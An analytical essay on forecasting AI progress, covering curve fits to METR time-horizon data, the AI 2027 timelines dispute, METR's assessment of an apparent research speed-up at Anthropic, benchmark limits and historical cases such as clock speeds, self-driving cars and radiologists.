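Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each data series. The first was a straight line, the second was a line that could break once, and the third was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Four more could bend upward at different rates. The last was a hyperbola, y = a + b ÷ (t0 − t), which reaches infinity at the date t0. On the time horizon's logarithmic scale, any upward bend means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

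Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which imitates a forecaster who receives new data over time. For the time horizon, it first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months. To test how much the result depended on a few data points, Epoch AI also removed observations and checked whether a different curve then performed best.

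The pair of lines predicted best on the three metrics where progress had sped up. It showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, where progress didn't speed up. This may be because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task, and recent training has not focused on such tight limits.

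The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but poor evidence about its future course. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Curves that agree closely over six months can reach a distant threshold years apart. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves, an advantage a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test could not have shown that an S-curve predicted better.

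A total can also grow faster each year even if none of its parts does. AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company earns 9 units and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. A superexponential curve would fit those years well, but the total can never grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up.

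### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known argument about curve shapes concerns the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Their timelines model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 45% probability that the horizon would grow superexponentially, before counting any help AI might give with research.

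In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that assumptions like this one largely determined the forecasts. One of the main complaints was that changing the model's starting conditions barely changed its forecast. The table shows how this can happen. It gives the wait for a horizon of 167 hours from three starting points, with a first doubling of four months in every case.

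| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29.5 months | 21.6 months |
| 1 minute | 53 months | 30 months |
| 1 second | 77 months | 35 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the predicted date by only 13 months, and the wait never exceeds 40 months, however short the starting horizon. The date therefore depends much less on the measured horizon than on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shrink. That rate is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

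Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They did not think the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland later conceded, however, that the corrections might move their median significantly. Both also defended publishing a flawed model if it was the least bad one available, because readers could then see where the dates came from and others could improve the model.

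The forecasters had two reasons for choosing an upward-bending curve. An AI that could do any task a person can, regardless of length, would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches one. Later doublings should also be easier than early ones if a two-year project requires nearly the same skills as a one-year project. These arguments reasonably support some superexponential growth, but they don't establish how fast the doubling times shrink or when the shrinking starts, and those two numbers determined the predicted date.

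Excluding superexponential growth is also a choice. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a forecaster who had worked with the simulation describes setting the probability of such growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. METR's doubling time has since fallen from seven months to less than four. This fits an upward bend better than a steady seven-month trend, though a single change in trend when reasoning models arrived would also explain most of it. Naam cites a different measure, the horizon at 80% success for real work inside OpenAI, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

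### A break in the trend at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR looked for a change in the rate of progress, using data that outsiders normally never see. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 people, and examined test scores for unreleased models. Their main indicator was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

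A milestone three years away at the earlier rate would be 19 months away at 1.9 times that rate. At the ends of METR's plausible range, it would be 28 months away at 1.3 times the earlier rate and 12 months away at 3 times.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured speed-up would not be real.

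Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 make that reading harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a one-off gain explains part of the rise. According to Rodriguez in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring such a gain. Allowing for it reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. A one-off gain worth six months brings every later date forward by six months, while doubling the rate of progress halves the remaining wait.

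It is uncertain how unusual the Mythos run was. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's jump in scores, gives a guess of roughly 10^27 operations, about what the longer trend in training compute would predict. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

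Outsiders can't judge that reply. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

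The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. METR credited most of it to AI, but thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, since scores began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under supervision. Staff impressions are harder to use as evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which is far more than a doubling of progress. Either they overestimate the help they get, or something other than their own work limits the pace.

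METR said it may have overestimated the speed-up because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It said it may also have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had recently risen further and because benchmark scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world.

These margins matter in practice because Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring once AI doubles the pace of its research progress. In August it reported a speed-up of less than two. Rodriguez says that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that the company has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed that threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

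### Could rising spending explain it?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that progress had sped up. The cause is disputed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but didn't rule it out for experiments.

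Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If AI doubles what researchers can do and compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which makes it twice as fast overall. AI then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the total speed-up to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

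The weak point is that Tadepalli has no figure for what Anthropic spent and infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do. The calculation also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, but in practice Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training models and serving customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company buys less compute and AI's share is larger. By Tadepalli's estimate, though, that share would return to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Interviews with staff also support the argument. One researcher told METR that the limits were now ideas and compute, no longer code.

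The two explanations lead to different curves. If better AI is enough to speed up research, each new model should shorten the wait for the next, and progress could keep accelerating. If experiments need more computing power each time, progress accelerates only as long as Anthropic can keep supplying it. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

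## When a benchmark stops standing for real work

A forecaster can correctly predict when an indicator will reach a threshold and still be wrong about the real work it was meant to represent. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that if researchers had measured time horizons on chess, they might have credited the programs of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days. Chess programs kept improving, so a forecast of their playing strength could have been accurate. But anyone who took a day-long chess horizon to mean that machines could do a day's office work would have been wrong by decades.

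Software tasks resemble the work that forecasters want to predict much more closely than chess does, which makes it harder to see where they differ from that work.

### Tests that models exhaust or have already seen

A forecaster who extrapolates from scores on a saturated benchmark predicts a slowdown that isn't happening. METR's time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure it only with tasks that models often fail. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

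If a model saw the answers during training, its score is too high. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. HCAST supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks. If leaked answers helped every model equally, they would raise all the time horizons without changing the trend much. They would make progress look too fast if later models had memorized more of them. This is plausible, but Witkin doesn't demonstrate it.

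SWE-bench Verified was for years the standard benchmark for AI programming. It gave a model a description of a real bug in an open-source program, and automatic tests checked the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

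These two faults make high scores hard to interpret. Suppose that for 10% of the problems, the tests reject any correct solution that doesn't match some detail of the original fix. A perfect programmer who had never seen those fixes would score about 90%. A model that scored 95% would probably have memorized some of them, so someone forecasting when models will reach 95% would be predicting when they memorize the fixes.

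Passing the tests also doesn't make a fix usable. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that the programs' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean that about 40% of the problems had a fix that was acceptable without further human feedback.

### When the test changes

When models get close to the maximum score on a benchmark, its creators often add harder tasks, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. In early 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon test with version 1.1, which revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, for a total of 228.

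The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 21 months between these models, the horizon doubled four times on the old test, or about once every 5.2 months, and almost six times on the new one, or about once every 3.6 months.

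Those two models are an extreme case. Across all the models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires 7.4 doublings, so this change would shorten the wait from 40 months to 32. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

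In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) measured how much the change stretched the scale by fitting a line to the base-2 logarithms of the horizons of seven models tested on both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The slope was 1.206, so each doubling on the old test corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137. A forecaster who plots old estimates for early models and new estimates for later ones would mistake some of this effect for progress.

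With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the converted doubling time could be anywhere from 119 to 162 days. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 models to reliably detect a 10% stretch. An undetected stretch of that size would move a date that is 30 months away almost three months earlier.

### Gaps in the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them) and 27 are closed.

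Only seven of the 62 models in the audit have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All the open-weight models have compute estimates but no horizons. Most of the closed models have horizons, but 19 of the 27 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecast of time horizons from training compute therefore has to rely on seven data points, none of them from 2026, when progress was fastest. Even those seven depend on compute estimates, and Kaplan has since written that outsiders usually overestimate the figures for Claude models.

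The audit also found that 52 of the 71 main measurements, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon programme. Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If the 52 horizons were each typically off by a factor of two, in random directions, their average would be off by only about 10%. But if METR's tasks made all 52 horizons twice as long as they should be, the average would be twice as long too. A narrow range around a forecast based on these data doesn't account for such a shared error.

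Even a count of 52 measurements overstates the amount of evidence. Costa lists horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 models, which would account for all 52. METR calculates each model's two horizons from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent.

The 73% figure applies only to Costa's sample. Costa chose models partly to compare compute with capability, which favours sources like METR that report one comparable number for many models. A broader collection of benchmark results would probably depend less on METR. Still, METR is the main source of time horizons, and a forecaster who uses them has few independent measurements to check them against.

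### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people, and unwritten goals. It also involves judgment, which models are worse at.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains why this is hard to fix. Developers also train models on automatically scored tasks, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overestimate performance on real work unless its creators can build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. Kwa and colleagues rated their own tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment. Witkin observes that no model in their original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure shows that messiness mattered but not how much it matters now.

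The human times also come from unusual conditions, because METR paid contractors to do tasks in projects they didn't know. On problems in METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. A task that counts as eight hours on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the project about 30 to 90 minutes. If the ratio were the same for every task, a horizon based on the engineers' times would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings behind the published one, or 8 to 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

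Witkin argues that the difference is probably larger for long tasks, which would make the trend too steep. METR replies that its tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error of this kind would have little effect on the doubling time. If the times were right for the shortest tasks but eight times too long for the longest, the range would shrink from 13.3 doublings to 10.3, and a seven-month doubling time would become nine months. The trend would be noticeably slower but still exponential.

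The recent trend is more vulnerable to this error because it covers a smaller range. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on version 1.1 doubled about six and a half times. If the whole eightfold error fell within that range, the doubling time would nearly double. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

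### How much reliability a job requires

An employer who can't check every result needs a success rate far above 50%. Epoch AI estimated that the one-hour task horizon of early 2025, measured at 50% success, would fall to less than a minute at 99%.

The calculation uses odds, which are 1 to 1 at 50% success and 99 to 1 at 99%. On METR's curve for that model, the horizon shrinks roughly in proportion as the odds rise, so a one-hour horizon at 50% success becomes 60 ÷ 99, or about 0.6 minutes, at 99%. METR says some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more. At 98%, the odds are 49 to 1, and the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would shrink to about 33 minutes.

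Nobody has measured horizons at such high success rates, so these figures depend on the curve keeping the same shape at those rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

People also fall short of 99% reliability. METR's contractors completed about half of the one-hour tasks they attempted, though some gave up out of boredom or lacked the right expertise. For many jobs, a fair standard for AI is the success rate of the employee who does the work now, which is probably well above 50%. That standard is harder to meet when a job combines several abilities and AI lacks one of them.

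### What OpenAI and Google measured

AI companies can see how their models do on real work, and in late 2026 two of them published data. In September, OpenAI reported how often coding agents had succeeded at tasks from its researchers, grouped by how long a person would have needed. An AI system judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded those that remained uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

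OpenAI's November update reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Some of that rise may come from a change in the tasks. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have started to delegate different work as the models improved, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Even with no improvement in the agents, moving from an equal mix of the two to three times as much monitoring as coding would raise the overall success rate from 52% to about 66%.

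Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, though AI was automating parts of that research with people still involved. Google's data on task length cover only one period, so they show a level but not a trend.

### The 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used data from Google and OpenAI to calculate the length of task that each company's models complete with 80% success. He got nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He set the OpenAI figure higher than the company's own data imply to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He found that horizons estimated from the models' capability scores were still much longer, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

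Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. These estimates assume that five points on the capability index correspond to one doubling. METR's November measurements imply a range of 4.5 to 7 hours, which would reduce the gap for OpenAI to between 17 and 25 times, still very large.

OpenAI's published success rates allow another rough check. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives two points, which are enough to determine the S-shaped curve that METR uses.

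| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.4 |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's, but it comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. It is also very sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. METR has warned that, under its method, better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

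The 50% length is more dependable because it lies close to the data. It is about one-twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Differences in how well people know the work could explain all of that gap, since METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. This assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project. The same differences could explain much of Naam's 33-fold gap, but at least a 1.8-fold gap would remain.

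### Whether the gap will close

METR had addressed much of this criticism in January 2026, months before Naam made it. It said that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than the horizon. It added that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. METR still stood by the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which it considered more important than any single model's horizon.

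These limits answer the criticism that METR confused its tasks with real work. But METR had also used the trend to predict that within a decade AI would independently do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. It argued that this would hold even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. At seven months per doubling, a tenfold error shifts the predicted date by only about two years. By the same reasoning, Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months each.

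That reply works only if AI improves as fast on real work as on benchmarks. At OpenAI, it seems to have improved more slowly on real work. According to iXBT, the company's internal version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the benchmark horizon should have doubled about 1.9 times between March and October. By the calculation above, the length of real tasks AI could complete doubled 1.4 times at 50% success (once every five months) and only 0.4 times at 80% (once every 19 months).

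The next table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI, 16 minutes on real work and 8.8 hours on benchmarks, and assumes that the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on real work | Wait until real work reaches 8.8 hours | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33 times |
| 5 months | 25 months | about 120 times |
| 12 months | 5 years | about 840 times |
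| 19 months | 8 years | about 1,400 times |

The uncertainty about the rate therefore matters much more than whether the gap today is 17-fold or 33-fold, a difference of one doubling. Seven months of data can't settle the rate, especially when the tasks keep changing. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more high-level work, so a four-hour task in October may have been harder than one in March, and the agents may have improved faster than the success rates suggest. If the researchers instead learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the agents improved more slowly than those rates suggest. To separate these effects, OpenAI could run its newest agents on the tasks its researchers delegated in March.

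## When other technologies limit or replace the one extrapolated

A forecast about a whole occupation could be wrong even if OpenAI knew exactly how fast its agents were improving at real research tasks. Most jobs also depend on abilities, equipment and permissions that follow their own trends. Forecasters had this problem with aircraft, lamps and computers long before they drew trend lines for AI.

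### Where the finding comes from

Technology forecasts can fail when the forecaster overlooks changes in a technology's surroundings, such as the arrival of a supporting or competing technology. *Forecasting and Management of Technology* (Porter, Cunningham and Banks, 2011), a textbook, lists this error alongside bias and faulty assumptions, without ranking the three. HandWiki's *Technology Forecasting* (2022), an online encyclopedia article, credits the textbook for a stronger claim, that ignoring related fields is one of the most frequent reasons forecasts fail. Neither text gives the count of failed forecasts needed to support that claim.

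One example of a supporting technology comes from Joseph Martino, a mathematician and US Air Force officer who wrote an early book on forecasting. Martino argued in 1983 that digital computers would have been impossible without the transistor or another part that was as cheap, reliable and power-efficient. This is not literally true, since the ENIAC computer ran on vacuum tubes in 1946. But according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), ENIAC weighed 27 tons, so nobody could have put a machine like it in every office.

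In *How Forecasters Forecast*, a radio interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Martino described how the speed of propeller aircraft rose slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off between 400 and 500 miles per hour because propellers lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. Jets did not have this limit. A forecaster who extended the propeller trend would have overestimated how fast propeller aircraft could fly. One who saw the limit but overlooked jets would have underestimated how fast aircraft would become.

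Lighting efficiency improved more smoothly. Candles, kerosene lamps, acetylene lamps and Edison's first electric bulb work in different ways, but their efficiencies lie close to a single trend line. Martino thought a forecaster in 1940 could have extended that line to predict something like the gallium arsenide diode, though he didn't believe anyone had.

An indicator that measures a function, such as light per unit of energy, can therefore outlast one that measures a particular device. METR's time horizon is more like a measure of function, since it covers both the early language models and the reasoning models that replaced them. But it measures only one function, and the parts of a larger system rarely improve at the same rate. The National Research Council points out that processing speed, disk capacity, printing and bandwidth improved at different rates in desktop computers. The Council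 also warns that forecasters can have all the relevant data and still miss hidden dependencies between systems.

### The latest date and the earliest date

A target that needs several abilities together is reached when the last of them is ready, but if any one of several routes would be enough, it is reached as soon as the first one works.

Suppose a technician writes software, operates customers' computers and drives between sites, and AI needs a time horizon of eight hours, or 480 minutes, in all three. The job is hypothetical, but the doubling times are close to those METR found in 2025.

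| Ability | Horizon now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 4 months | 2.3 | 9 months |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 4 months | 7.9 | 32 months |
| Driving | 100 minutes | 20 months | 2.3 | 45 months |

AI can do the whole job after 45 months. A forecaster who looked only at software would predict nine months, which is three years too early. Nine months would be right for a customer who would be satisfied with any one of the three services.

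Many real targets combine the two rules. If the technician can also do the job remotely, AI has two routes. Working on site requires all three abilities, which AI would have in 45 months, while working remotely requires only the first two, which it would have in 32. The forecast for the job is the shorter time, 32 months.

The same threshold may not suit every ability. If the technician never spends more than half an hour at a time on a customer's computer, that ability needs only 3.9 doublings, or 16 months. For driving, 45 months is far too short, because these horizons are for 50% success and nobody would hire a driver who failed on half of all long trips.

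A target that requires several abilities at once will tend to be met later if it is uncertain when each ability will be ready. Suppose each of the three abilities has a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2028. If their dates are independent, there is a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) that all three are ready by then and an 87.5% chance that at least one is. If all three depend on one general ability, they will tend to arrive together, and both figures will be closer to 50%.

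Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, report a similar difference between the computer designer Gordon Bell's own forecasts. His predictions about hardware were mostly too cautious, while those about software milestones such as speech recognition tended to be too optimistic. Speech recognition needed better methods as well as faster chips, and the methods took longer to develop.

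### When AI can do only part of a job

AI can save a lot of work before it can do a whole job, but the remaining tasks limit the saving. Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl of IBM argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer can't speed up the steps of a program that have to run one after another. Applied to a job in which AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the law gives:

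speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes a person 40 hours, and AI can do 32 of those hours of work (p = 0.8) ten times as fast. Those 32 hours shrink to 3.2, the other 8 don't change, and the project takes 11.2 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast. If AI then becomes 100 times as fast as a person, the project takes 8.3 hours, which is 4.8 times as fast as without AI. The tenfold improvement in AI has sped up the project by only a third, and no further improvement on the same tasks can make the project more than 5 times as fast as without AI.

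Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, where steps that can run in parallel make up a larger share of the work. Employers may likewise ask for much more of the work that AI has made cheaper. Output can then grow by more than a factor of 5, although the 8 hours of human work still limit how quickly the original project can be finished.

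### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at up to 66 megahertz (million cycles per second) in 1993, and the Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz, or 3.8 gigahertz, in November 2004. That is almost six doublings in under 12 years, or about one every two years. Extending the trend for another decade gives roughly 120 gigahertz in 2014. Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

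The trend had depended on a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

With each new generation of chips, engineers made transistors about 0.7 times as long and wide, which halved their area. Capacitance (a measure of how much charge a transistor needs to switch) and voltage also fell to about 0.7 times their previous values, and clock speed could rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.48 times as much power. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same space, each using about half the power, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter.

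By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. At constant voltage, each new transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98 times as much power as an old one. Twice as many transistors in the same space then produce about twice as much heat. In 2004 Intel cancelled its planned successor to the Pentium 4, and in 2005 it began selling desktop chips with two processors instead of a single faster one.

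Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to add processors. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the graphics card whose speed roughly matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, has 16,384 small processors. They run at about 2.5 gigahertz, slower than the Pentium 4 of 2004, but each can do two operations per cycle, so together they reach 80 trillion operations per second.

Moravec had extrapolated operations per dollar, so his trend continued after clock speeds stalled. AI happened to benefit, because neural networks mostly need multiplications that can run in parallel. Programs whose steps must run in order gained much less. A forecaster in 2004 who knew that clock speeds were about to stall would still have needed to know which kind of program the forecasted technology depended on.

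### Self-driving cars

Several companies promised self-driving cars for the late 2010s. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin suggested that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In November 2017 General Motors announced plans to launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019.

One trend made such dates look reasonable. In California, Google's test cars drove an average of 1,244 miles for each time the human driver had to take over in 2015, and 5,128 miles in 2016, which is two doublings in a year. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. If that distance is the threshold, the cars needed another 6.6 doublings, which at the same rate would take a little over three years, until early 2020. The threshold is crude, since most of those takeovers would not have prevented a crash. The trend also slowed immediately, with the average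 reaching only about 5,600 miles in 2017 and about 11,000 in 2018.

Even so, the predicted date was fairly accurate for one suburb. In October 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Expanding it required detailed maps of each new city, depots, remote staff and permits, as well as good driving. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, opened its own driverless service to the public in San Francisco in 2022. But it lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

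Proving that a self-driving car is safe can also take longer than making it safe. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for RAND how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

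In 2026 driverless taxis are an ordinary service in a few places, but Waymo's roughly 450,000 weekly trips are only about one in 10,000 of all the trips Americans make. A forecast that "self-driving cars will arrive by 2020" was roughly right if it meant a first public service, several years too early if it meant service in several big cities, and still wrong in 2026 if it meant the replacement of most human drivers.

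### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals trained more radiologists instead. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI, so these figures don't rule out an effect. But following his advice would have made a shortage worse.

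Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, AI-supported breast cancer screening found at least as many cancers as the usual method, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and much of the reduction came from skipping the second reading when the AI rated the risk as low. A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan would have fewer readings to cut.

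Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A 2013 study of hospitals in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. By Amdahl's law, AI that read every image instantly would make such a radiologist 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, times as productive. The hospital could then manage with about a third fewer radiologists, but only if doctors ordered no more scans than before, and demand for scans has been rising.

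Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This correction is fair, but it addresses a different question from his original advice, which was about how many radiologists hospitals would need. Accuracy on images is only one of the things that determine that number.

### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

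People who expect rapid progress can accept all three cases and reply that AI itself will speed up the slow fields. In the technician example, the software horizon reaches eight hours after nine months. If AI then speeds up driving research so much that the driving horizon doubles every 10 months instead of 20, driving is ready after 27 months instead of 45. Computer use then arrives last, at 32 months. If AI also halves the doubling time for computer use, that ability is ready after about 20 months, and the whole job can be done after 27. This is a year and a half earlier than without AI's help, but still three times the nine months expected from the software trend alone.

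Some evidence supports the reply. AI has already made up much of its lag in computer use, although developers' own work on that skill may explain the gain. At Anthropic, AI had apparently removed writing code as a bottleneck, and a researcher there named ideas and compute as the remaining limits.

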